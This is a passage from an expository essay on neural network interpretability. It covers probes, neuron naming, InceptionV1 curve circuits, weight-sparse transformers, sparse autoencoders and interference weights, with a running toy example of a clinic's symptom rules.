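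The largest components of a direction may not matter even when the direction as a whole does. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B and translated its weights into weights on 16,384 features from a sparse autoencoder, using the same dot product as in the triangle example. They ranked the features by how strongly each affected the model's answer of "True" or "False". Only two of the probe's top 16 features were among the 16 that affected the answer most.

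Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller, at 12.2% and 8.5%, when the researchers chose features using half of the data and tested them on the other half. So this probe's weights are a weak guide to which features the model uses, though much better than chance, partly because a large weight has little effect on a feature that is rarely active. When the researchers took activity into account in choosing features, removing them changed 17.6% of answers.

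### Checking a detector by its behaviour

People rely on many detectors without understanding how they work. A nurse trusts a thermometer, for example, because other people have tested it against known temperatures. Similarly, if a probe or a neuron gives the right answer in thousands of varied tests, it may not matter that nobody can interpret its weights.

This is a good reply, but the tests have to be good too. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate one difficulty with a neuron that responds to pets. They imagine six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, where the neuron is active on the first three. Here is how three descriptions of it would score:

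| Description | Share of active pictures that fit | Share of fitting pictures that are active | Overlap divided by combined total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

You can't tell "pet" from "animal" by looking only at pictures that activate the neuron, or "pet" from "dog" by looking only at pictures that fit the description. The measure in the last column, which Bau and colleagues also used, distinguishes "pet" from both.

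Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures for scoring descriptions. They randomly deleted correct labels or added wrong ones, either of which should lower a description's score. Only five measures passed both tests, and AUC, which many probe studies report, was not among them.

A high AUC can mean little. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons that could detect particular two-word phrases and found an average AUC of 0.988 across 1,500 phrases, but the text that activated each neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase.

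Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues did a more careful check. They tested their feature for bright, clean events on new data, then compared only events that were similar in five other respects, such as the number of light pulses. The feature's AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.79, which was still high enough to pass. They also added artificial pulses of the noisy kind to the inputs, which lowered the feature's activation, as it should if the name is right.

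A detector that passes such tests can be a meaningful input to another rule, as a thermometer reading is in the clinic's rule. But the tests don't make the detector itself readable, and they cover only the kinds of cases somebody thought to try. A nurse can tell from the clinic's rule what would happen to a patient with a cough and no fever, even if the clinic has never seen such a patient. Researchers had to test a deception probe on sarcastic text to find out that it reacts to sarcasm, because nobody could tell that from its weights.

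## Explaining an input by the units that compute it

Instead of testing a detector on more and more cases, researchers can try to find out what its inputs mean by reading the units that compute them. But those units have inputs too, so the same problem comes up again one layer further down. The regress rests on three claims:

1. To read a unit, a person has to know what its inputs stand for.
2. Most of those inputs are the outputs of other units.
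3. The only way to find out what a unit's output stands for is to read that unit.

If all three are true, nobody can read a unit without first reading every unit that feeds into it, directly or indirectly. In a network whose layers only pass numbers forward, this chain has to end, because a unit in the fifth layer is at most five steps from the network's inputs. A reader can also stop sooner by rejecting the third claim and naming a unit based on the examples that activate it or on what later layers do with its output.

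Explaining each unit by the units that feed it eventually ends at the network's inputs, but the explanation can be very long. If every unit has 100 inputs, 10 billion routes lead from the network's inputs to a single unit in the fifth layer. But a reader who has named a unit once can use the name wherever that unit appears. If each layer has 100 units, the reader then has only 401 units to read, including the one in the fifth layer.

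Suppose that the clinic's doctors want to find patients with exactly one of the two symptoms. No single linear threshold unit over fever (f) and cough (c) can do this, but three units can:

h₁ fires if f + c > 0.5

h₂ fires if f + c > 1.5

the output fires if h₁ − h₂ > 0.5

The output rule on its own is as unreadable as 2x₁ + x₂ > 2.5 was without names for its inputs. But a reader who starts with h₁ and h₂ can name them "at least one symptom" and "both symptoms", and then read the output as "at least one symptom but not both".

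### Tracing units back to pixels

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) explains units in parts of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, by the earlier units that compute them. One example is a family of units that detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. These units get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers.

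The weights from an earlier curve detector to a later one at the same angle form a 5-by-5 grid, with one weight for each position. The positive weights trace a curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. So the later unit fires when the earlier one detects short pieces of curve in the right places. Earlier detectors for the opposite angle have negative weights along the same curve. A person can read this grid as a template, like the ones for handwritten digits, except that each weight multiplies how strongly the earlier unit detects a piece of curve at that position, instead of the amount of ink there.

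The earlier detectors depend on still earlier ones, down to the first layer, whose filters people can read as pictures. Olah points out in the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that this readability is why researchers often look at first-layer weights and rarely at any others.

To check their account, the researchers wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, without any training. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the resulting curve detectors responded to artificial curves of a range of sizes and angles in about the same way as the trained ones. This is impressive evidence, since a serious misunderstanding at any layer would probably have spoiled the result. It doesn't show that the trained detectors do nothing else, and Olah and colleagues say they don't understand the role of many smaller weights.

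InceptionV1 also has a unit that detects cars. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) visualized what the unit's weights respond to at each position and found car windows above wheels. This rule is about as readable as a rule over hidden activations gets. But in the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that seem mainly to detect dogs, an example of superposition. A weight on one of those units therefore applies to both dogs and cars. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 connections.

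By the time of the talk, Olah's team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers.

### Multiplying the layers together

A reader can ignore the hidden units in some networks. If the units in a layer only compute weighted sums, with no threshold or other activation function, then a linear rule over their outputs is also a linear rule over their inputs, as with a change of coordinates. Multiplying the layers' weights together gives the weights of that rule, so any number of such layers reduces to one.

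Olah mentions the attention-only transformer, a language model without MLP blocks, as one special case. Its attention layers compute how much information to copy from each earlier token. Once those amounts are fixed, the rest of the model computes only weighted sums, from input tokens to output tokens. Most networks can't be reduced to weighted sums in this way because they have activation functions.

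Voss and colleagues sometimes multiply the layers' weights together, ignoring the activation functions or replacing them with the nearest linear operation. The result can still show what units detect. For example, one unit takes its strongest inputs from several units that distinguish black and white from colour, and the multiplied weights show that together these inputs detect an absence of colour in the centre of an area.

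Multiplying the weights through can also be badly misleading. Some units in InceptionV1 detect the edges of objects by responding to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, in either order. Fine detail on the left counts in favour of one order and against the other, so the two effects cancel in the multiplied weights, and the unit appears not to respond to fine detail at all.

The clinic's three units have the same problem. Ignoring the thresholds, the weight of fever on the output is

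1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0

and the weight of cough is also 0. A reader would conclude that neither symptom matters. In fact a cough changes the answer for every patient, from no to yes if they have no fever and from yes to no if they do.

### Naming a unit by what activates it

In practice, researchers explain a curve detector by naming the units between it and the pixels, rather than reading it as five layers of arithmetic on pixels. They usually choose the names by looking at what activates each unit. One common method, feature visualization, repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to make a unit respond as strongly as possible. Voss and colleagues describe the resulting pictures as automatic variable names.

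These pictures can show what a unit responds to when photographs are ambiguous. One InceptionV1 unit fires for photographs of dogs' heads, but it could be responding only to snouts or to a special kind of fur. The picture Olah shows has eyes, a snout and fur arranged roughly as on a head, so "dog head" is a better name for the unit than "snout" or "fur".

The examples that most excite a unit can also suggest the wrong name for it. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) found that many of the photographs that most excite one curve detector are of clocks. To find which part of a photograph excited the unit, they multiplied each of its inputs by that input's weight, which gives the input's exact contribution to the total. The contributions came from curves. They corrected a name based on the unit's behaviour by looking at its inputs from the layer below, which already had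 names.

Another unit, 4a:406, misled Cammarata and colleagues in the opposite direction. In tests with drawn curves, it looked like a detector for upward-facing curves that also responded, oddly, at two other angles. In photographs, it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. They say the unit is better described as detecting tilted circles, but admit that the name is partly subjective.

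As with neurons in language models, weaker activations are harder to name. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each had activated one of the curve detectors. Images that activated the detector strongly reliably contained a suitable curve, but strong activations were rare. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the detector's average output. Some of the other images were probably mislabelled, since many of the curves were subtle and Cammarata began to see afterimages.

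The researchers expected to understand the curve detectors in a week. They spent months on a family of ten neurons, although they say the basic idea was clear at first glance.

No amount of testing could cover every input. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, a number with 237 digits. Olah notes that programmers face the same difficulty and deal with it by reading the code, which is a finite description of what a program does on every input. Reading a network's weights could likewise help us understand what it does on every input.

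### Naming a unit by how later layers use it

Olah remarked that a variable can also get its meaning from how it is used. If a program computes y = x + 5 and then sends a reminder on day y, then y is a date and x is probably a date too. Similarly, later units in InceptionV1 use its curve detectors to build detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces, as we would expect if the curve detectors really detect curves.

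Removal tests work for units as they do for probes. When Olah's team removed a detector for heads and necks facing right, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

But identifying a unit by how other units use it can involve circular reasoning. Part of the evidence that a unit detects circles is that it gets its input from curve detectors, and part of the evidence that those are curve detectors is that a circle detector uses them. Without other evidence, both labels could be wrong.

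Olah and colleagues describe a circuit in InceptionV1 that illustrates how serious this could be. The circuit spans three layers and has one pathway for dogs' heads facing left and another for heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and both then feed into units that respond to a head facing either way. Suppose the two pathways were exact mirror images, and a researcher could see the connections between these units but no photographs. The researcher could call the first pathway "left" and the second "right", or the reverse, and the connections would make equal sense. Seeing which pathway responds to a single photograph of a dog facing left would show which labels are correct.

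A network's outputs can also help us avoid explaining units only in terms of other units, because the outputs already have names. InceptionV1's final outputs stand for kinds of object that people chose, and a language model's outputs are tokens. A reader can therefore trace a unit's effects forward to these named outputs. This can take as few steps as there are layers left, so it is easiest for units near the end of the network.

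A unit's use may also vary with context. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) describes studying how small language models handle relative clauses. Several features seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the examples that activated them most strongly suggested that many had a more specific role. The features' use in this task suggested different names for them than their behaviour on the whole dataset did.

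Olah and colleagues therefore combine several kinds of evidence. Of their seven arguments that the curve detectors detect curves, four are about which images activate them, two are about how the network builds them (including the version built by hand), and one is about how later units use them. The arguments support each other, but they still need some independent evidence.

### Training networks with fewer connections

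Tracing a unit's inputs would be much easier if it had only a few. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each table to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was left.

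They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string of text. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and other single coordinates) that could still do it when every other node was frozen at its average value. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted code equally well.

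The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the model, one neuron is positive for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark the model writes. Each step can be described plainly, and the first step takes the tokens themselves as input.

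Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages the output of an "opening bracket" detector over all the text so far, then compares the average with a threshold. With invented numbers, a simple list with 1 opening bracket in 10 tokens averages 0.1, and a nested list with 2 in 10 averages 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But 2 brackets in 20 tokens also average 0.1, so the model should close a long nested list with only one bracket. An extra opening bracket in an earlier comment should make it close a simple list with two.

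Gao and colleagues tested both predictions on the full model, and both were right. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Reading the rule revealed these failures without anyone having to try thousands of lists, which is the benefit people hope for.

These circuits leave out many connections. The string circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections that its main components have to the rest of the model. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their description add another 1,217. Some nodes also have other functions elsewhere.

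The circuits also may not show how the models really work. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but presented evidence that the circuits don't match the models' true computations. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that freezing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce models that compete with the best. They had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A year later, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the same limit as an ongoing challenge.

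Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether single weights in such models have a meaning across all kinds of text. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short test for those places, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". A description passed if restoring the weight only in the places it picked out recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The table gives the share of non-zero weights with a description that passed:

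| Model | On the text used to write the description | Reliably, on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, another dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but most of the remaining weights still have no reliable description. The first column also shows that it is easy to find a description that fits the examples at hand, even in a dense model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that their descriptions cover when a weight matters, not what it computes, so the descriptions name weights by behaviour and don't explain them through other units.

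Another approach limits how many neurons can be active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block to be active at each token. A language model wrote a description of each neuron and used the description to guess which new examples would activate that neuron. Its guesses were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for a dense model that predicted text equally well, where chance is 50%.

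For the sentence "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give the word "eat" 95% of its usual probability. Some of these neurons respond to particular words, one responds to hunger, and others promote verbs. In 15 further examples, the median circuit had 12 neurons. But the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons in each block as the dense model. When the researchers trained a smaller dense block to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron became a mixture of about 150 sparse neurons.

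Most people want to understand existing models, but a simplified copy may work differently from the original. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that removes most of a trained model's attention connections. The connections that mattered afterwards overlapped with the original ones only to a limited extent, though more than chance would predict. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a tool that replaces a model's MLP blocks with sparser, more readable approximations. In a small test network whose workings the researchers knew, the tool could turn a multi-step calculation into a sum of one-step calculations, which gave the same answers but misrepresented the steps.

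### Networks that may not divide into features

All of this work assumes that a network's activations can be divided into parts that each mean something. Smith questions the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that a network's computation consists entirely of operations on directions in its activations, each representing one feature that people can understand. Smith accepts that many such directions exist but doubts that they account for all of the computation.

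A computer program may use a variable to count how many times it has repeated a step. The counter doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output, and a person can understand it only by understanding the program around it. Smith expects some of a network's features to be like this counter. Looking at which texts activate those features would be of little help, but tracing how the network computes and uses them might still help.

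Smith's deeper argument, which draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, resembles the regress. If we explain a chess player's choice of move by saying that the player consults a mental picture of the board, we still have to explain how the player chooses a move using the picture. The explanation must eventually reach a process that produces good moves without consulting another picture or rule. Smith calls the knowledge in such a process tacit. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a search through many future positions favoured it. The reasons for the choice may then exist only in the search as a whole, not in any part that a researcher could label.

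Smith has since become more confident, writing in a later review of the essay that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong". Smith asks how a feature for a concept could itself understand the concept, and thinks the infinite recursion this leads to probably refutes the strong hypothesis.

That objection to reading units one at a time seems too quick. A curve detector adds up evidence from simpler detectors, which add up evidence from pixels, so the explanation ends in arithmetic and the detector doesn't have to understand curves. The reader does have to understand, but that requires only being able to say what each sum responds to.

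The point about tacit knowledge is harder to answer. AlphaZero's search is an ordinary program, and a person can read each of its steps, but no single step contains the reason for a move, and reading them all doesn't give a short explanation of the move. Smith uses the example mainly to show that a system can act on knowledge it doesn't store in any one place, and would be fairly surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model's weights.

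A commenter on Smith's essay pointed out that existing methods can't tell whether a network lacks separate features or has features that people can't understand. Smith replied that one could look for a part of a network that clearly does a job but doesn't work by combining feature directions. The difference matters for theories of how networks work, but it matters less to someone trying to read a rule, because the rule's inputs lack usable names either way. The reader could still trace those inputs back to pixels or tokens, but the only correct description of them might be the calculation itself. Gao and colleagues also say that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

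## Replacing opaque inputs with named features

Nobody could trace every unit in a large language model as carefully as Olah's team traced curve detectors, so many researchers try to give linear rules better inputs instead. Some train a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activations as a long list of features, and then work out what each feature means. Others build a concept bottleneck by naming the concepts first and training a network to score each one.

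Anyone who reads a rule over named features has to trust the names. If a feature labelled "cough" actually records something else, the rule will look readable, but readers will misunderstand it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder turns a list of activations, x, into a longer list of features, z, and then tries to rebuild x from z. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard version as

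z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here W_enc (the encoder) and W_dec (the decoder) are tables of weights, b_enc and b_dec are lists of biases, and x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average of

|x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The squared term measures the error in rebuilding x. The sum penalises active features, so that only a few of the m features are above 0 for any one input. λ sets the strength of this penalty. For one language model, Korznikov and colleagues turned 2,304 activations into 73,728 features, of which 80 to 320 were active at a time.

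Each feature has its own encoder weights, e, and its own bias, b, and its value is above 0 exactly when e·x + b > 0. A feature is therefore a linear threshold unit over the activations, except that its output varies by degrees once it fires. Its weights are as hard to read as a linear probe's, so its name has to come from somewhere else. (In a design called TopK, only a fixed number of the largest features stay active, so whether a feature fires also depends on the others.)

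Take the layer that stored sport, cooking and law as three directions in two coordinates. Suppose that an autoencoder has learned these three directions, for both its encoder and its decoder, with every bias at 0:

| Text mentions | Activations | Sport feature | Cooking feature | Law feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sport | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sport and cooking | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
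| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The right features fire unless a text mentions all three subjects, although their values are too small when it mentions two.

A linear rule over these features can also separate texts that mention one or two of the subjects from texts that mention none. It adds up the three features and accepts a text when the total is above 0.25. No linear rule over the two activations can do this, because its weights on the three subjects always add up to 0. The autoencoder's ReLU step makes the new rule possible, so replacing the activations with features does more than change the axes.

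### How features get their names

To describe a feature, researchers usually show a language model the passages that activate it most strongly and ask what the passages have in common. Korznikov and colleagues used up to 15 passages per feature. To test each description, they gave it to a language model with 100 new passages, half of which activated the feature, and asked which ones did. For one fully trained autoencoder, the guesses were right 90% of the time.

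Oikarinen and colleagues note that some well-known studies of sparse autoencoders scored descriptions on a mixture of the most strongly activating passages and random ones. This method failed their checks with deleted and wrongly added labels. Random passages are rarely near misses, so a description that is too broad can still score well.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to images in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* by captioning small patches of each picture. They found that the resulting scores did not correlate with the usual measures of autoencoder quality, such as how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations, and that those measures did not correlate with each other. Their own test also mixes top-scoring and random images, but they checked it in a survey of users.

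Some features can be named from weights alone. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiplied each feature's encoder weights by the token embeddings to see which tokens turn the feature on, and its decoder weights by the model's output weights to see which tokens it promotes. These are dot products, like those that gave each word its weight in a rule over averaged embeddings.

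In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of the features promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". That share depends on cut-offs Liu and Deng chose. But when they removed one of these features, the score of its top token nearly always changed more than when they removed a comparable feature without a coherent group.

A feature can also mislead readers when its value is 0. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) review 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and describe a problem called absorption, in which a specialised feature replaces a broader one in some cases where both should apply. Suppose a dictionary, the full set of features, has one feature for cities and another for Paris. Training penalises using both features more than using one, so it may leave the city feature at 0 whenever Paris comes up. A reader who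 saw a weight on "city" would wrongly expect it to apply to Paris.

### Are rules over features as accurate?

A linear probe and a probe on autoencoder features apply the same kind of rule to different inputs. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) writes the linear probe as θ·A, where A is the list of activations for a text, and the autoencoder probe as θ·Z_k, where Z_k is a short list of chosen features.

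In the largest comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, they picked the features whose average values differed most between the yes and no examples, then trained a logistic regression on them. They used 16 features when they wanted an easily interpreted rule and 128 when they wanted accuracy. More features generally gave better results.

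The rules over features beat the standard methods on raw activations only 2.2% of the time. Kantamneni and colleagues also considered a practitioner who tries every method and keeps whichever does best on validation data. This person would choose features for 14 of the 113 tasks and get slightly worse results on average than someone who never tried features. Features also didn't help when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, although the researchers had expected them to.

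Taking each feature's highest value across the whole text, instead of its value at the last token, raised the win rate to 19.6%. The rate fell back to 8.7% when the rules over activations could also use the whole text. Some favourable results in other studies may therefore come from weak competitors. Lamsiyah and colleagues agree that the choice of competitor matters but warn that it may not explain every disagreement, since the studies also differ in their models and data.

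More recent studies are consistent with a modest loss of accuracy. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) trained probes for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The probe on features was less accurate than the probe on raw activations, but it had a few large weights and the rest near zero, while the probe on activations spread its weight thinly over thousands of coordinates. For images, *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) trained probes on either raw activations or features to distinguish 100 kinds of object. For two of the three networks, nearly all accuracies were above 90%.

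### What people learned from the features

Kantamneni and colleagues looked at the single most useful feature for each task. Four of these show how differently a name can relate to a rule:

| Task | Description of the feature | AUC of the feature alone | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this place in Italy? | Names of researchers and scientific authors | 0.989 | It responds to Italian things, so the description is wrong |
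| Does this sentence contain "living room"? | Mentions of living rooms | 0.99 | It doesn't respond to the French translation |
| Did this headline appear while Obama was president? | Strings of numbers | 0.782 | It seems unrelated to the task |
| Did an AI write this text? | Full stops and other punctuation | 0.82 | AI texts in the data more often end with a full stop |

"Mentions of living rooms" is an example of a feature name that is nearly right. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the feature's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.64. Someone who had read the name would not have expected this, and tests on English text could not have revealed it.

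The punctuation feature is a success because its name makes a flaw in the data visible. Another feature seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, and it often didn't match the labels in a well-known collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. When three language models voted on 1,000 of these sentences, the result differed from about 25% of the labels. On sentences with wrong labels, the grammar feature alone did better than a rule over 128 features, which did considerably better than a rule over raw activations.

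But Kantamneni and colleagues could find both flaws without an autoencoder. They ran their ordinary punctuation-sensitive probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that punctuation activated it most. They still see advantages in using features, because public websites already describe many of them and a rule over features can separate influences that an ordinary probe combines into one score.

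### Comparisons with random features

A rule can be accurate, and its features can have plausible descriptions, even if the autoencoder has not found the features the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by creating artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 coordinates, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four autoencoder designs, each with exactly 3,200 features.

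An autoencoder can rebuild activations quite well from the wrong features. When some true features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, all four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. But TopK recovered only 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other designs almost none.

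The true features of a real language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues made comparison autoencoders with some of their weights fixed at, or held close to, random starting values. The main results, on scales where 1 is perfect, were:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Guessing from descriptions when features are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
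| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These comparisons are less damaging than they look. The strongest competitor kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, which allows the direction to turn by up to about 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a true feature can then reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, so the competitor can still learn a lot from training.

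A linear rule over features also takes its inputs from the encoder and never uses the decoder, so the most relevant comparison is with the autoencoder whose encoder is random and fixed. In one setting, a single feature from this autoencoder detected concepts with 65% accuracy, compared with 70% for a feature from a trained one and 50% for guessing. Only about 30% of the random encoder's features scored above 0.7 on the description test. A trained encoder is better, but chance explains a surprising amount of its success, because among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept.

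*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that an autoencoder with a random encoder scored well below a trained one on all six benchmarks in the study, but still reached 0.744 on concept detection. Scrambling the decoder made no real difference to scores on three of the benchmarks, including the one for descriptions, because those three test only the encoder.

Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising current evaluation methods, not giving a verdict on sparse autoencoders. Rebuilding activations well can be valuable in itself. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) use it to prove limits on a model's prediction error, and they explicitly set aside whether the features are interpretable.

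### Different features from the same data

Training an autoencoder twice on the same activations can produce quite different features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites research by Paulo and Belrose in which two runs on a Llama model shared only about 30% of their features.

Delisle and Tan found that the most important features in GPT-2 were less likely to reappear in a second run than features chosen at random. They measured importance by how much worse the model's predictions became when they removed a feature. An average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in the second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

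They trace this to massive activations, a few enormous values that make the activations vary mostly along one direction. In the middle layers of the models they studied, that direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variation. An autoencoder can rebuild it in many ways. Suppose that the large component is (10, 0). One feature with the direction (1, 0) and a value of 10 rebuilds it exactly. So do two features with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) and a value of 8.33 each:

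8.33 × (0.6, 0.8) + 8.33 × (0.6, −0.8) = (10, 0)

Many other pairs would work too, and each training run may produce a different one. Removing one member of the pair leaves (5, −6.67), because nothing cancels the second coordinate. The removed feature then seems very important, but only because of how the autoencoder happened to divide the large component.

A penalty on the size of the features favours the single feature, since 10 is less than 8.33 + 8.33. TopK has no such penalty. When Delisle and Tan added one for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that matched across runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations.

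Massive activations also inflate the share of variation explained, the usual measure of an autoencoder's success. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variation but only 67% of the variation outside the dominant direction. Removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards made the most important features far more repeatable in the affected models. Across the whole dictionary, though, between 44% and 68% of features still matched.

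A feature that appears in only one training run can still respond to exactly what its name describes, and a rule that uses it is no harder to read. But the name then applies to that autoencoder, and nobody should assume that the network has a corresponding part. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues guarded against this assumption in their study of a neutrino detector by training several autoencoders and drawing conclusions only from patterns that recurred.

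### Names that fail under intervention

Like a linear probe, a feature can track a topic reliably but have little to do with how the network handles it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which a model completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method ranked the model's features by how closely they were associated with its answers. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%.

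Guo and colleagues compared two ways of predicting the effect of removing a single feature. One used a linear probe's weight on the feature, and the other calculated how sensitive the model's output was to small changes in its activations. Where removal had any effect, the sensitivity calculation predicted the right direction 91% to 97% of the time, while the probe did so 17% to 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. This may be partly because the probe read only the last token, so it predicted no change for features that were active elsewhere.

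The probe's weights still describe the probe correctly, but the language model may not respond to a change in a feature the way the probe does.

### Interference weights

Superposition makes it difficult to read a network's own weights between features at two successive layers, even if researchers have named those features perfectly. For example, it would be hard to tell from the weights how strongly "sport" in one layer promotes "football" in the next.

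Return to sport, cooking and law, and suppose that a network only has to copy each of them to the next layer. The copies have to pass through two coordinates. Multiplying the direction that stores one feature by the direction that reads another gives the effective weight between them:

| From | To sport | To cooking | To law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
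| Law | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The network needs only the weights of 1. The others are a side effect of squeezing three features into two coordinates, but a reader who took them at face value would conclude that the network treats cooking as evidence against sport. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, a note they describe as preliminary. In their small artificial networks, the useful weights were similar from one training run to the next, while the interference weights often weren't. The two kinds can also overlap in size, so ignoring the small weights doesn't reliably separate them.

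In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson found interference weights in a real one-layer language model. For example, the model can follow the token "IN" with "E" to complete "ACETYLCHOLINE". But the largest weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model outweigh it, so it does little harm.

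This weight connects two tokens, so both ends have clear names. It is also arithmetically correct, since "IN" does raise the score for "utions". A person could still draw the wrong conclusion from it about how the model completes words. A suppressor variable's weight can also mislead people, but it makes the rule more accurate, while an interference weight is useless or harmful.

Turner and colleagues measured how much each weight affects the model's predictions and whether it improves them. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect increased the prediction error by only about 0.01 nats (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits). But rewriting the model in terms of tokens, positions and features had expanded its 2.9 million weights to about 331 million, and roughly half of the weights they sampled were helpful on average. Even for a one-layer model, a reader would still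 have tens of millions of weights to interpret.

Interference weights arise when people translate a network's existing rules into features. A rule trained directly on named features doesn't have them, because its weights don't have to pass through a narrow layer.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck avoids the search for names by starting with them:

1. People choose a list of concepts and label training examples with them.
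2. A network learns to give each concept a score.
3. A simple rule, often a linear one, makes the decision from the scores.

A network might read a patient's notes and output scores for fever and cough, which the clinic's rule would then combine. A nurse who notices that the network has missed a cough can correct the cough score and run the rule again.

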